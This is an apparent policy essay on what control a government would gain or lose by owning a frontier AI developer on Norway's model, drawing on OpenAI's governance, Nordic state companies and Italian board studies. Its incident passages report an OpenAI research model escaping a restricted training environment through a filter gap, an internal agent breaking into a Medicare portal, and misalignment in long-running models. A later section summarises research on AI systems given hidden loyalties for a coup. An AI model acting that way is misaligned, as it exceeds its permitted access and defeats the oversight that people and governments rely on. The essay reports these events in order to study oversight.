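
OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its restructuring in October 2025 left that nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in formal control of the operating company. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the equity, slightly less than Microsoft. Its power over the board comes from a special class of shares, called Class N, and not from the size of its stake. Anthropic uses the same letter for shares without votes.

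The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states, so OpenAI needed them not to object. Between them they obtained 20 concessions. According to Delaware News (2025), Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, secured a commitment that the Foundation would have sole authority to appoint the company's directors, as well as the power to remove them. The company also had to adopt the Foundation's mission. In an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the Foundation keeps these powers as long as it holds its Class N shares. Both texts give the power to appoint to the Foundation alone, but neither calls the power to remove "sole", so neither text rules out a role for other shareholders in removing a director.

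Besides choosing directors, the Foundation can halt the release of a model through its safety committee. Anthropic's trust has no such power, and a Norwegian ministry could stop a release only by winning a vote to instruct the board. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the campaign group Not For Private Gain listed the power to halt a release among the main gains. It called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal but still thought the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The group has since become more guarded about that power.

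One reason for caution is that the people who are supposed to supervise the company also run its board. When the restructuring took effect, all of the Foundation's directors except Zico Kolter were also directors of the operating company, including its chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, attends the company's board meetings as an observer. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two Foundation directors would not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, who was appointed later, is also a Foundation director and an observer, which fits that commitment.

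The overlap keeps most Foundation directors informed, because they read the company's board papers and hear its executives answer questions. They do not depend on notices like those Anthropic's trust receives. But if the company's board approved a risky release and the Foundation moved to remove the directors responsible, most of its own members would be voting on whether to dismiss themselves. The two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board could object, but they could not outvote the others.

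Legal power over an AI company can fail in practice, as it did at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board, which then controlled the whole organisation, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. This is only one case, and the directors weakened their own position by explaining so little. But they had the legal authority to dismiss him and could not make the decision last. The employees could credibly threaten to leave, and an AI company without its researchers is worth very little. A government that elected a majority of the directors would face the same threat.

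## What control over a frontier AI company would the government give up?

A government that owned 51 per cent of a frontier AI company and followed Norway's model could choose most of the directors and prevent a takeover by anyone else. It would have little chance to influence decisions about how the company trained, used or secured its models before they took effect. Executives and their staff sometimes make those decisions within minutes, while a shareholders' meeting takes at least two weeks to call. A government official on the board would learn more and learn it earlier, but could not stop a misbehaving model any faster.

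Suppose the company is listed, with one class of shares and no corporate assembly. Shareholders elect six of its nine directors and employees elect the other three. With 51 per cent of the votes, the state can fill all six seats and instruct the board. If the company has adopted the shorter notice period, an extraordinary meeting takes two weeks to a month to arrange. No such company exists, so the evidence on how a developer makes these decisions comes mainly from OpenAI, which described several of its failures in 2026.

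### Starting a training run

The board would approve the money for the computing power that large training runs need, probably as part of a yearly budget, and the executives would decide when to start each run and what to train. At its quarterly meetings, the ministry would hear about spending on chips and data centres, but probably not when a run was due to start or what the company expected the new model to be able to do.

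The company would also set its own safety conditions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model called Astra posed a Critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework committed it to pausing development of such a model, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the company's first for safety. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company was already rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. A shareholder would not have had a vote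 on either version.

By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. The ministry that holds the state's shares could ask to read such a document, but the company could decline unless the state used its shareholder majority to order disclosure.

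The government would probably give up less control over training runs than over other decisions about models, because even a slow owner may have time to stop a run. If a run lasts four months and the ministry learns of it in the first month, a shareholders' meeting can still order the board to stop it before the model is finished. The company would by then have spent a lot of money, and private shareholders would bear 49 per cent of the loss. But the ministry would first have to know about the run and have some reason to fear it.

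### Using a new model inside the company

A developer's own staff usually work with a new model before any customer does. Executives can normally allow this without asking the board, let alone the shareholders.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a model that the company had given to some of its staff. The model was trained to work on difficult problems for long periods, and its persistence gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. It failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

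An outside owner would most likely have learned of this when OpenAI published it in July. Customers couldn't have complained about the model because none of them had it. Published policies don't fully solve this problem, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly for the European Union's AI law, covers only some internal use. In August Altman told a newsletter writer that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against their developers' intentions, and a ministry without special access would have learned this only when the public did.

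OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. An owner could sensibly time its questions to these reviews, but the company conducts them and decides whom to tell. If the ministry wanted to restrict internal use by a vote, staff would have been using the model for weeks before the meeting.

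### Releasing the model

The board of the imagined company could decide on major releases itself, have a committee oversee them as OpenAI does, or leave them to the executives. The shareholders would have no part in any of these arrangements.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, who heads its safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A majority owner would have had no more say in a decision to release it.

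The launch of an important model can move a listed company's share price, so the board would have good reason not to tell the ministry the date in advance. If the company announced a launch for the following week, the state could not hold a shareholders' meeting before it. The state could use a later meeting to order the model's withdrawal, but people who had already downloaded the model would still have it. Withdrawal would work for a model that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can switch it off.

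The state would also need a lawful reason to withhold a profitable model, because the private owners would bear 49 per cent of the cost. Its case would be strong if the model exposed the company to large lawsuits, but weaker if the danger fell almost entirely on outsiders while the company stood to profit. It is hard to predict how a court would apply the ban on unreasonable advantages to a benefit for the general public. The state's power to instruct the company is therefore least certain when public safety and profit conflict.

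### Protecting the weights, and why secrets don't suit a shareholders' meeting

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and try to remove its safeguards. Security staff decide how to store the weights, within the budget and level of risk the board accepts. The ministry might know the company's general approach, but a sensible company would tell very few people where its defences were weak.

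The state may know about a security threat that the company does not. Suppose the intelligence service discovers that a foreign government has recruited an employee with access to the weights. The ministry wants the company to cut off access for several hundred people at once. The company would lose weeks of work, and the board hesitates. To bind the board, the ministry has to demand a shareholders' meeting and state its purpose. The company then sends the notice to every shareholder. The foreign government and its recruit could read it at least two weeks before anything changed.

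Vaguer wording would not help much. If the proposal merely told the board to tighten security, the other shareholders would ask why, and the ministry would have to refuse to answer. The share price would probably fall on the news that the largest owner considered the company insecure. Two or three private co-owners could all sign confidentiality agreements and meet behind closed doors, but a listed company has thousands of shareholders. If the state confided only in the largest of them, it would give them information that the others lacked.

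The state's votes would also be on record. The Norwegian Government has promised to publish how the state votes, except where publication could harm the company.

Replacing directors without revealing a secret is easier, because the meeting can remove them without giving a reason. The state could elect a board that would act on the warning, without ever mentioning the intelligence. But everyone would realize that something was badly wrong if the state suddenly tried to replace the board, and the new directors would still take office at least two weeks after the warning. The intelligence service would do better to call the company's head of security, which it could do even if the state owned no shares.

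### Halting work after an incident

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model broke out of a restricted training environment by finding a gap in its internet filter, and contacted an outside chatbot about a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

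OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also stopped running them with tools. The company decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with improvements.

OpenAI now has a central system for stopping models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks the models running across the company's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is built to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it breaks down itself. The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and judge how serious it is.

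No owner could usefully take part at that speed. It could more reasonably ask to decide when work may resume and on what conditions. OpenAI set those conditions itself. It would first check that its fixes worked and complete more tests in which people tried to defeat them. The pause lasted 11 days, so training would have resumed before the shareholders could meet, even if a majority owner had heard of the escape the same day and demanded a meeting at once.

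In another case that year, a government was slow to act mainly because it did not know anything had happened. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

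Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the team emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

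The delay therefore had several causes. For up to 54 days, OpenAI itself may not have identified the breach, and if it hadn't, no owner or director could have learned of it from the company. OpenAI then knew about the breach for 29 days before the agency did. A ministry with shares might have heard about it during that time if one of its quarterly meetings had fallen then and the executives had brought it up. The government itself caused the last nine days of delay.

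The table applies the Norwegian notice periods to these dates. It assumes that the state demanded a meeting on the day in the first column.

| Demand for a meeting | Earliest meeting | Latest meeting | What had happened by the earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August, when OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach | 26 August | 12 September | OpenAI had not yet told the agency |
| 10 September, when OpenAI emailed the agency | 24 September | 10 October | The agency had confirmed the weakness in its portal on 15 September |
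| 20 September, when the research model escaped | 4 October | 20 October | OpenAI's pause had ended on 1 October |

If an owner ministry had known on 12 August, it could have telephoned Services Australia and had the portal secured the same day. It could also have arranged a shareholders' meeting before OpenAI contacted the agency, but it would not have needed one. Australia has since responded as a lawmaker. It is considering mandatory reporting of such breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). It also plans a dedicated regulator with significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

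A majority owner would be stronger in practice than these dates suggest. A minister could telephone the chair within an hour of hearing about an incident, and the Finnish state spoke with Fortum almost every day during the Uniper rescue. The board would not have to do what the minister asked, but a board that receives a demand for its removal has two weeks to give way, and may well do so.

### Replacing the chief executive

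The board decides whether to dismiss the chief executive, and the ministry might not be told beforehand, because a planned dismissal at a listed company is usually inside information. If the ministry wants a new chief executive and the board refuses, the state can elect six new directors in two weeks to a month. They could dismiss the chief executive on the day they are elected, even if the three employee directors voted against it.

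The state could replace the directors at a shareholders' meeting, but a leadership crisis at an AI company can be over before one is held. The crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023 lasted four days, too short for an owner with 51 per cent of the votes to hold a meeting. Such an owner might still have settled the dispute by announcing on the first day which side it would support, because the directors would have known it could vote them out. In 2015, a statement from the Norwegian trade minister was enough to make Telenor's chair resign.

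### Selling the company

The state would keep almost all its control over a sale of the whole company. It could block a merger, and the company would have to send shareholders the plans before the vote. A buyer could acquire the private owners' 49 per cent but could not force the state to sell its shares.

The state has less protection if the company sells only part of its business. In companies the state owns with others, the Norwegian Government leaves the purchase and sale of subsidiaries to management as a "clear general rule". If the developer kept its best model in a subsidiary, the board could sell that subsidiary to a foreign buyer without asking the shareholders. The board might also license a copy of the weights. It may not abandon the line of business defined in the company's articles, but a buyer might need only one model to get most of what the government was trying to protect.

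The state could instruct the board not to make such a sale if it learned of the plan in time. But sellers normally keep negotiations secret, and a board might not tell even its largest owner until the contract was ready to sign.

### What an official on the board would add

If the government dropped the Norwegian rule and put a ministry official in one of the six board seats its votes already control, it would still elect the same number of directors. It would gain an official who read the board's papers and heard its discussions, but lose a director chosen for other expertise.

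| Decision | What the official would add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Sight of the budget and any risk report that reaches the board | Control over changes during the run |
| Use a model internally | The chance to ask how the model had behaved | Failures that staff had not reported upwards |
| Release a model | Questions beforehand, and one vote in nine if the board decides | A vote if the executives decide alone |
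| Protect the weights | A confidential setting in which to press for better security | A majority, unless four other directors agree |
| Halt work after an incident | A place at an emergency board meeting, perhaps within a day | Any part in the first hours |
| Replace the chief executive | Early knowledge of the board's doubts, and one vote | The power to decide alone |
| Sell the company or part of it | Early sight of offers that go to the board, including some that need no shareholder vote | Freedom to warn the ministry without the board's consent |

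The greatest gain from board seats would probably be confidentiality. Nine directors can discuss a suspected theft of weights without warning the thief, and their decision binds the executives immediately. A shareholders' meeting can bind the board only after public notice. Owner dialogue can be confidential, but it binds nobody. In the example of the recruited employee, an official on the board could argue for cutting off access that same week, but would need four other votes and might not be able to show the other directors the intelligence behind the request.

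A board can also meet much sooner than the shareholders can, and Fortum's board met often during the Uniper crisis. Directors could probably have met during OpenAI's 11-day pause to discuss whether training should resume. In quiet periods, though, weeks may pass between board meetings, and a company can start using a new model internally in that time.

The minister would not automatically learn what the official knew, because directors must keep the board's discussions confidential. In the subsidiary example, the official might know for weeks that the board was negotiating with a foreign buyer while the ministry, which had the votes to stop the sale, knew nothing. The board could agree to inform the ministry, but it could do that even if no official sat on the board.

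A director's duty to the company would cause more trouble at a frontier AI developer than at a bank or a telephone company. If a release would probably make money but carried a small risk of a disaster that would mostly harm other people, a government official on the board would have to vote for what was best for the company. The official could still argue for caution, because directors can consider the company's long-term interest and the company might not survive a disaster it caused. But they could not put the public first whenever the two interests conflicted, so on some of the most important votes they would have no more freedom than the outside director they replaced.

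Even a well-informed and determined official would depend on what executives brought to the board, as Telenor's directors did. A director of OpenAI could have learned of the Medicare breach in August only if someone had passed on the security team's findings. The company's tests missed the failures of its long-running model, so nobody had a report of them to pass on.

To stop a model within minutes, a government would need people inside the company's operations or a rule requiring the company's staff to act. Directors do not watch training runs, and neither they nor shareholders would have noticed the escape of 20 September before the monitoring system detected it. The official who manages the state's shares would also need technical help to judge a safety report, since that work does not teach anyone to tell a sound test of an AI model from a poor one.

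## What does keeping officials off the board protect against, and how good is the evidence?

Keeping officials off company boards is meant to keep regulation impartial, leave responsibility with the board, shut out party and regional demands, protect private co-owners, and make the state invest on market terms. Other laws and practices provide much of this protection, and would still do so if an official became a director. Studies from Italy link politicians on boards to larger workforces and lower profits, but researchers have barely tested whether civil servants have the same effect.

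### Five protections

The Norwegian Government says it keeps officials off company boards so that regulation stays impartial. If a ministry official had approved a telephone company's budget as a director, colleagues who decide what the company may charge rivals for using its network might hesitate to set a price that would make the budget unworkable.

Barring the official removes this conflict, but the state still owns the shares. Norway deals with that by assigning ownership and regulation to different parts of government. Milhaupt and Pargendler (2017), in *Governance Challenges of Listed State-Owned Enterprises Around the World*, compared eight countries and found that Norway's trade ministry voted the shares in Telenor while the transport ministry regulated the company. At Equinor, then called Statoil, the petroleum ministry voted the shares and a separate directorate supervised the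 oil companies. In *The State's ownership administration*, the Norwegian Government accepts that the two roles can be harder to separate when a company has goals other than profit. A government that bought shares in an AI company for safety reasons would have this difficulty.

Second, keeping officials off the board makes it easier for the state to hold the board responsible. If an official on the board votes for an investment that fails, the ministry has to judge its own employee's decision when it next assesses the board, and the other directors can reply that the state agreed with them. Instructions from the shareholders' meeting can also make it unclear who is responsible, and they can make the state liable. An official who votes as one director among nine gives no such instruction, so the state's caution about instructions probably limits its liability more than the bar on officials.

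Directors from outside government are also less likely to serve a party or a region, because they do not depend on a minister for their next promotion. Milhaupt and Pargendler use the Brazilian oil company Petrobras to show what can happen without such distance. The government kept the company's prices well below the world market to fight inflation, which caused large losses. The governing parties also chose many of its executives, some of whom rigged bids to fund politicians' campaigns. Petrobras has written off more than $2 billion in corrupt payments. Barring civil servants from the board would not have stopped parties from choosing executives, and Norway's bar did not stop its governments in the 1970s and 1980s from putting jobs and regions ahead of profit.

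Private co-owners lose if the state makes a company sell to it cheaply or do it unpaid favours. Norwegian company law forbids this regardless of who sits on the board, but an official on the board could make it easier to hide, for instance by steering contracts towards the government. The official would also learn unpublished information that other investors lack. Keeping officials out has not ended such suspicions. According to Milhaupt and Pargendler, the Oslo Stock Exchange has written to Statoil questioning whether its management's statements reflected private information or aims other than profit.

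The last protection comes from European law. The agreement that extends the European Union's single market to Norway prohibits state aid that distorts competition. The Norwegian Government lists six conditions that must all hold before a measure counts as aid:

- the recipient is an undertaking, meaning that it engages in economic activity
- the aid comes from public authorities
- it favours certain undertakings or the production of certain goods or services
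- it gives the recipient an economic advantage
- it distorts competition
- it could affect trade between the countries in the agreement

The fourth condition usually depends on whether a comparable private investor would have provided the capital on the same terms. If an AI developer needs NOK 10 billion and private investors would want an expected return of 15 per cent, a state that accepts 5 per cent to keep the company in Norway gives the company an advantage. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces the rules in Norway, can investigate, and so can Norwegian courts. A government under these rules would therefore take a legal risk if it offered a developer cheap capital in return for slower releases.

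Keeping officials off the board makes it easier to show that the state behaved like an investor. Otherwise the same official might request state money as a director and then help the ministry decide whether to grant it. But Sweden and Finland have matching EU rules and put officials on boards, so the prohibition on state aid does not depend on the Norwegian practice.

### What happens when politicians sit on boards

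The most detailed evidence on politicians as directors comes from Italian utilities. In *Board Composition, Political Connections and Performance in State-Owned Enterprises*, Menozzi, Urtiaga and Vannoni (2011) studied 114 gas, water and electricity companies from 1994 to 2004 and traced the backgrounds of 1,630 directors, largely through internet searches. The average board had 6.14 members, of whom 5.58 had political connections. A local government was the largest shareholder in about four fifths of the 838 yearly observations.

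Each additional politician on a board was associated with about 2 per cent more employees, or roughly three jobs at the median utility, and with a return on invested capital about 0.4 percentage points lower, against an average of 6.9 per cent. The estimate for returns meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance. The researchers used earlier data on each company to guard against the reverse explanation, that large or struggling utilities attract politicians. This makes it more credible that the politicians caused the differences, but can't prove it.

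Ownership and legal form seem to have mattered more than having politicians on the board. Utilities whose largest owner was a local government had returns about five to seven points lower than those whose largest owner was private. Returns also rose by about one point for each year after a utility became a limited company, a step most Norwegian state companies took long ago. Menozzi and colleagues suggest that independent directors imitated the politicians, but their estimate of those directors' effect is too imprecise to support this.

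The study defined a politician broadly, as anyone with a present or past seat in parliament or in local or regional government, any party member, or anyone with well-known party ties. A career civil servant with none of these would have counted as a non-politician. If such officials did harm, their presence in the comparison group would have made the politicians look better than they were.

Private companies often seem to gain from political connections. Menozzi and colleagues conclude that most earlier research, including work on American and German companies, found a positive effect on value or performance. In France, by contrast, companies with politically connected chief executives created more jobs in contested electoral areas and were slightly less profitable. A well-connected director may help a private company win contracts or favourable rules, but a utility that the local government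 already owns has less need of that help.

Two Italian reforms offer a better test, because the companies did not choose them. The first made companies under public control appoint more women to their boards. The second stopped them from giving executive posts to people who had held local political office nearby in the previous two years. Neither reform applied to companies in which public bodies held only a minority stake. Baltrunaite, Cannella and colleagues (2021), in *Board composition and performance of state-owned enterprises*, compared 3,473 publicly controlled companies with 3,124 minority-owned ones between 2008 and 2018. The make-up of the two groups' boards had changed in similar ways before the reforms, so the reforms probably caused the later differences.

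Compared with the exempt companies, the share of women on boards rose by about 4 percentage points and the share of politicians fell by about 2. Profits rose by about 1 per cent of the companies' assets, and borrowing fell slightly, while productivity did not measurably change. Local services such as public transport, water and waste collection improved more in regions and sectors where publicly controlled companies employed a larger share of workers. The improvement in services is useful evidence because a public utility can raise its profits by providing a worse service.

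Removing politicians can explain only a small part of the gain if the earlier estimates are roughly right. Menozzi and colleagues' figures imply that a fall of 2 points in the share of politicians would raise returns by less than 0.2 points, while Baltrunaite and colleagues found an improvement at least five times as large. The two teams measured profit differently, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Baltrunaite and colleagues' finding that boards improved mainly because more capable men and women joined and less capable men left. They estimated each director's ability from the productivity of the companies that person had served. The reforms came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed.

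### Why the studies do not settle the question of officials

None of this Italian research compares ministry officials with outside directors. Politicians need votes and may want jobs for their supporters, while a career official usually has neither motive but must obey a minister. An official might therefore do less damage than a politician, or a different kind. A 2008 Italian law came closer to the Norwegian rule by providing for a municipality's current civil servants, and those who had worked there in the past three years, to be kept off the boards of its utilities. Menozzi and colleagues welcomed the law, but their data end four years before it was passed.

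In *Government directors as a double-edged sword for strategic change*, Wang, Chang and Wang (2023) judged government directors strong at providing resources but weak at monitoring. If this is also true of ministry officials, a government that wanted to monitor a company would gain less from a board seat than it hoped.

Norway offers little to compare, because officials have been barred from the boards of its state companies for half a century. In *The Inferior Performance of State Owned Enterprises*, Goldeng, Grünfeld and Benito used data on all registered Norwegian companies in the 1990s to study markets where state-owned and private companies competed. Ownership made a difference to performance even after they allowed for market share and concentration. The article that followed, *The Performance Differential between Private and State Owned Enterprises*, reports that private companies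 did significantly better overall, measured by return on assets and by costs relative to sales.

Norwegian state companies therefore lagged behind private ones in a decade when civil servants were already off their boards. The rule did not close the gap, though the gap might have been wider with officials on the boards. The data also predate the 2002 white paper, which introduced much of Norway's present practice, so they are weak evidence of how the companies perform now.

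A comparison between Norway and Sweden looks more promising, since only Sweden puts its ownership officials on company boards. Ludvigsen's thesis, *State Ownership and Corporate Governance* (2010), examined the choice of chairs, chief executives' pay and the size of dividends at state companies in both countries from 2000 to 2005. The results on pay and dividends were consistent with the idea that politicians and directors care about their reputations and re-election. Ludvigsen concluded that political influence possibly made these decisions less efficient. Because the sample included Norwegian companies, keeping officials off boards evidently does not prevent political influence. The results also varied between the two countries, but Norway and Sweden differ in many other ways, which could explain the variation.

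There is less research on whether the rule makes responsibility clearer. Klausen and Winsvold (2019), in *Corporate governance and democratic accountability*, studied companies owned by Norwegian local government, where moving services into companies raises concerns that nobody will answer to voters for them. Baltrunaite and colleagues cite this work as evidence that companies become more accountable when politicians can't manage them, but it again concerns politicians rather than officials.

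A convincing test would track companies before and after a ministry official joined the board and compare them with similar companies whose boards stayed the same. Sweden and Finland could provide the cases. To be informative about frontier AI, the test would also need a better measure than profit. A director who delayed an unsafe model would lower the company's return that year, and most of these studies would count the delay as harm.

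### Could a government turn the models to its own ends?

People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and others, who can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without most of them. The group might build AI systems that openly obey one leader, hide such a loyalty inside systems that others trust, or keep the most capable models for itself. The researchers worry about heads of government as well as the leaders of AI companies.

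A government with an official on a developer's board would be somewhat better placed to do this. The official could learn before parliament or the courts what the strongest models could do, and could argue for a special government version with fewer restrictions. The Norwegian Government says it organises theatres and the broadcaster NRK as companies partly to limit political control over artistic and editorial decisions. The same reasoning applies to AI models that many people rely on for information.

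But one director in nine can't order engineers to build anything. A government with most of the votes can replace every director the shareholders elect, which is a far greater power, and the Norwegian rule does not limit it. The rule makes misuse by a government slightly harder to carry out and to conceal, but it would not stop a determined government.

Keeping officials off the board may even help the company's own leaders if they are the danger. Executives who wanted to build hidden loyalties into a model would prefer an owner who met them four times a year and had no one on the board. Milhaupt and Pargendler note that managers of state-owned companies already face weak discipline, since nobody can take over the company against the state's wishes and an implied state guarantee makes bankruptcy less of a threat. How a country should weigh these risks depends on whether it has more to fear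 from its government or from the people who run the company. The Norwegian rule developed around banks, mines and oil companies, whose executives could lose a great deal of money but were unlikely to overthrow a government.

The conflict between owning and regulating would also be sharper for AI than for telephones. A telecoms regulator that gets a price wrong costs customers money, whereas a regulator of frontier AI might have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. For example, an official on the board might vote for a budget that assumes a June release, and in May the safety agency under the same ministry might find a dangerous flaw. The agency would then have to block a plan its own ministry had supported, and could expect awkward questions about why the official had not noticed the flaw.

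Keeping the official off the board would spare the agency this embarrassment, but a delay would still lower the value of the state's shares. The OECD's milder approach already partly solves the problem by barring officials who take part in regulating a company from serving as its directors. Norway's approach also protects against the subtler influence of colleagues in the same ministry, which is real but hard to measure.

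### An owner can apply pressure without a seat

An owner who can dismiss the directors has little need for a board seat to influence the company. For example, Telenor's chairman resigned after Norway's trade minister said she lacked confidence in him. Milhaupt and Pargendler report that the country's petroleum ministry has admitted to exercising influence through informal meetings as well as votes.

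Milhaupt and Pargendler describe four ways the United States tried to limit its own influence over the companies it rescued in the 2008 financial crisis.

| Company | Government's position | Limit on its influence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, cars | Controlling stake; appointed ten of the 12 directors | Its directors had to be independent, though it could still remove them | It generally stayed out of daily management |
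| AIG, insurance | Nearly 80% of the votes | A trust held the shares | A court found that the trust had not operated independently |
| Citigroup, banking | About 34% of the shares | It copied the other owners' votes on routine matters, but voted freely on directors and major transactions | It later sold its shares |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, mortgage finance | Full control, with shareholders' votes suspended | None comparable | In 2012 the Treasury claimed their future profits |

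AIG shows that formal distance may do little to limit government influence. The trust agreement stated that the government did not expect the trustees to intervene in daily management. Yet a federal court noted in 2015 that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, had handpicked the chief executive, chosen directors carefully and kept hundreds of advisers on the premises. At General Motors, by contrast, the government had chosen most of the board but still largely left the company alone. The government's intentions may have mattered more than the legal arrangements. Milhaupt and Pargendler caution that the arrangements were too varied and too brief for firm conclusions, but they doubt that trusts and independent directors kept politics out.

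Defenders of the Norwegian rule can reply that informal pressure leaves the directors free to refuse. If they refuse, the state has to replace them at a shareholders' meeting, where the other owners can object and journalists will ask why. An official on the board could press the same demand at every board meeting without anyone outside hearing of it. This reply is good for a listed company but weaker where the state owns every share, because the minister can then change the board without facing another shareholder.

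The state also profits from its shares whether or not its officials sit on the board. Giving the shares to a ministry that doesn't regulate the company helps a little, but both ministries belong to a government that wants the income. After 2008 the American government sold most of its crisis holdings quickly, partly to reduce the risk of political interference, although it might have earned more by waiting. It kept control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and took their future profits at the private shareholders' expense. No rule about directors could have prevented that, since the Treasury acted through an agreement with the companies. The Norwegian rule can't remove the state's financial interest in a company it regulates, but that doesn't justify putting officials on the board, which would add a second conflict of interest.

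### Pressure on companies the state does not own

Governments can put pressure on companies without owning shares in them. The Norwegian Government has powers as lawmaker and customer, and says it can also influence private companies through dialogue, as it does public ones. It also holds that regulation should be the main way to protect civil security.

The US defence department's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 is an example. The department, an Anthropic customer, wanted to use the Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued. A federal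 judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The government had no seat on Anthropic's board and elected none of its directors. Keeping officials off boards does not stop a government from trying to decide how a company's models are used. The June order that led Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models also supports this conclusion.

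Even so, ownership would have given the government a quieter and more reliable method. Anthropic could refuse because the government had not chosen its directors, and could then ask a court to rule on the government's response. The dispute also took place in public, so voters and members of Congress could take sides. Under Norwegian law, a government with 51 per cent of the votes could have elected more obliging directors, or had the shareholders' meeting instruct the board to accept the terms, and the company would then have had no reason to sue.

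The legal protection for private co-owners would probably not have prevented this, because dropping the two restrictions might have made Anthropic more money by keeping a large customer. Ordinary citizens have the most to lose from mass surveillance, and most of them would have no vote at the shareholders' meeting.

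## Can a government recover the lost control without a board seat?

A government can recover part of the lost control by obliging the board to submit major decisions in advance, giving the company formal instructions every year, using laws that apply regardless of who owns the shares, or negotiating access to the company's staff and records. Norway has used the first three for decades. They give ministers more decision-making power than one board seat would, but they have been a much less reliable way for ministers to learn of bad news.

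### Statoil's article 10

Statoil was almost two years old when the Storting approved its articles in March 1974. Members had wanted the state oil company to be commercially free but also under parliamentary control, and they now disagreed about how to combine the two. The Conservatives wanted closer control, while Labour wanted a strong company with little interference. According to Meland's *The “Statoil article”*, the dispute almost brought down the government and led Statoil's board to resign. The parties compromised on article 10, which imposed a submission duty that went much further than anything earlier state companies had faced.

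Statoil's annual report for 1986 prints the article in English. The board had to put before the shareholders' meeting all matters that it presumed to involve "significant political questions or questions of principle", or that might have important effects on the nation and its economy. The article gave examples:

- plans for the coming year, and essential changes to them
- longer-term plans, including major stakes in other companies
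- anything likely to need more government money
- new types of activity, and where to locate important operations
- plans to exploit petroleum reserves in Norway or abroad
- half-yearly reports on the whole group

The minister was the only shareholder and could take note of a proposal, approve it or change it. If there was no time to ask first, the board could decide and notify the minister promptly afterwards. The Storting also wanted to be informed, and in June 1974 it resolved that the government should present a yearly white paper on the company (Norsk Oljemuseum, 2019).

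The procedure does not seem to have delayed planned acquisitions much. In May 1986 the shareholders' meeting approved the purchase of a West German plastics producer's factories, and Statoil took them over on 1 July. Ministers rarely overruled the company. Meland counts three instructions in the first decade, all issued in 1982–83 under a non-socialist government. They concerned equipment for the Heimdal gas field, Statoil's involvement on the Danish continental shelf and the Oseberg field centre. The count probably understates the article's effect, because a board that must ask first is likely to drop proposals it expects the minister to reject.

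Other state companies, including Telenor and the broadcaster NRK, later adopted similar articles. Statoil removed its own in 2001, when private investors bought shares. From then on, a plan put before the shareholders' meeting would have gone to every investor as well as the minister.

### What the Mongstad refinery showed

In 1984 the Storting approved an expansion of Statoil's refinery at Mongstad, north of Bergen. The expansion cost about three times the original estimate. The table combines two histories from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, Stangeland's *When an iceberg grew into a mong* and Eide's *Arve Johnsen’s departure*.

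| When | Estimated cost | Who had the information |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | NOK 4.2 billion in 1983 prices | The Storting, which approved the project |
| 1985 | The budget would not hold | Statoil's management |
| Early 1987 | NOK 6.8 billion | The Storting, through the yearly article 10 plan |
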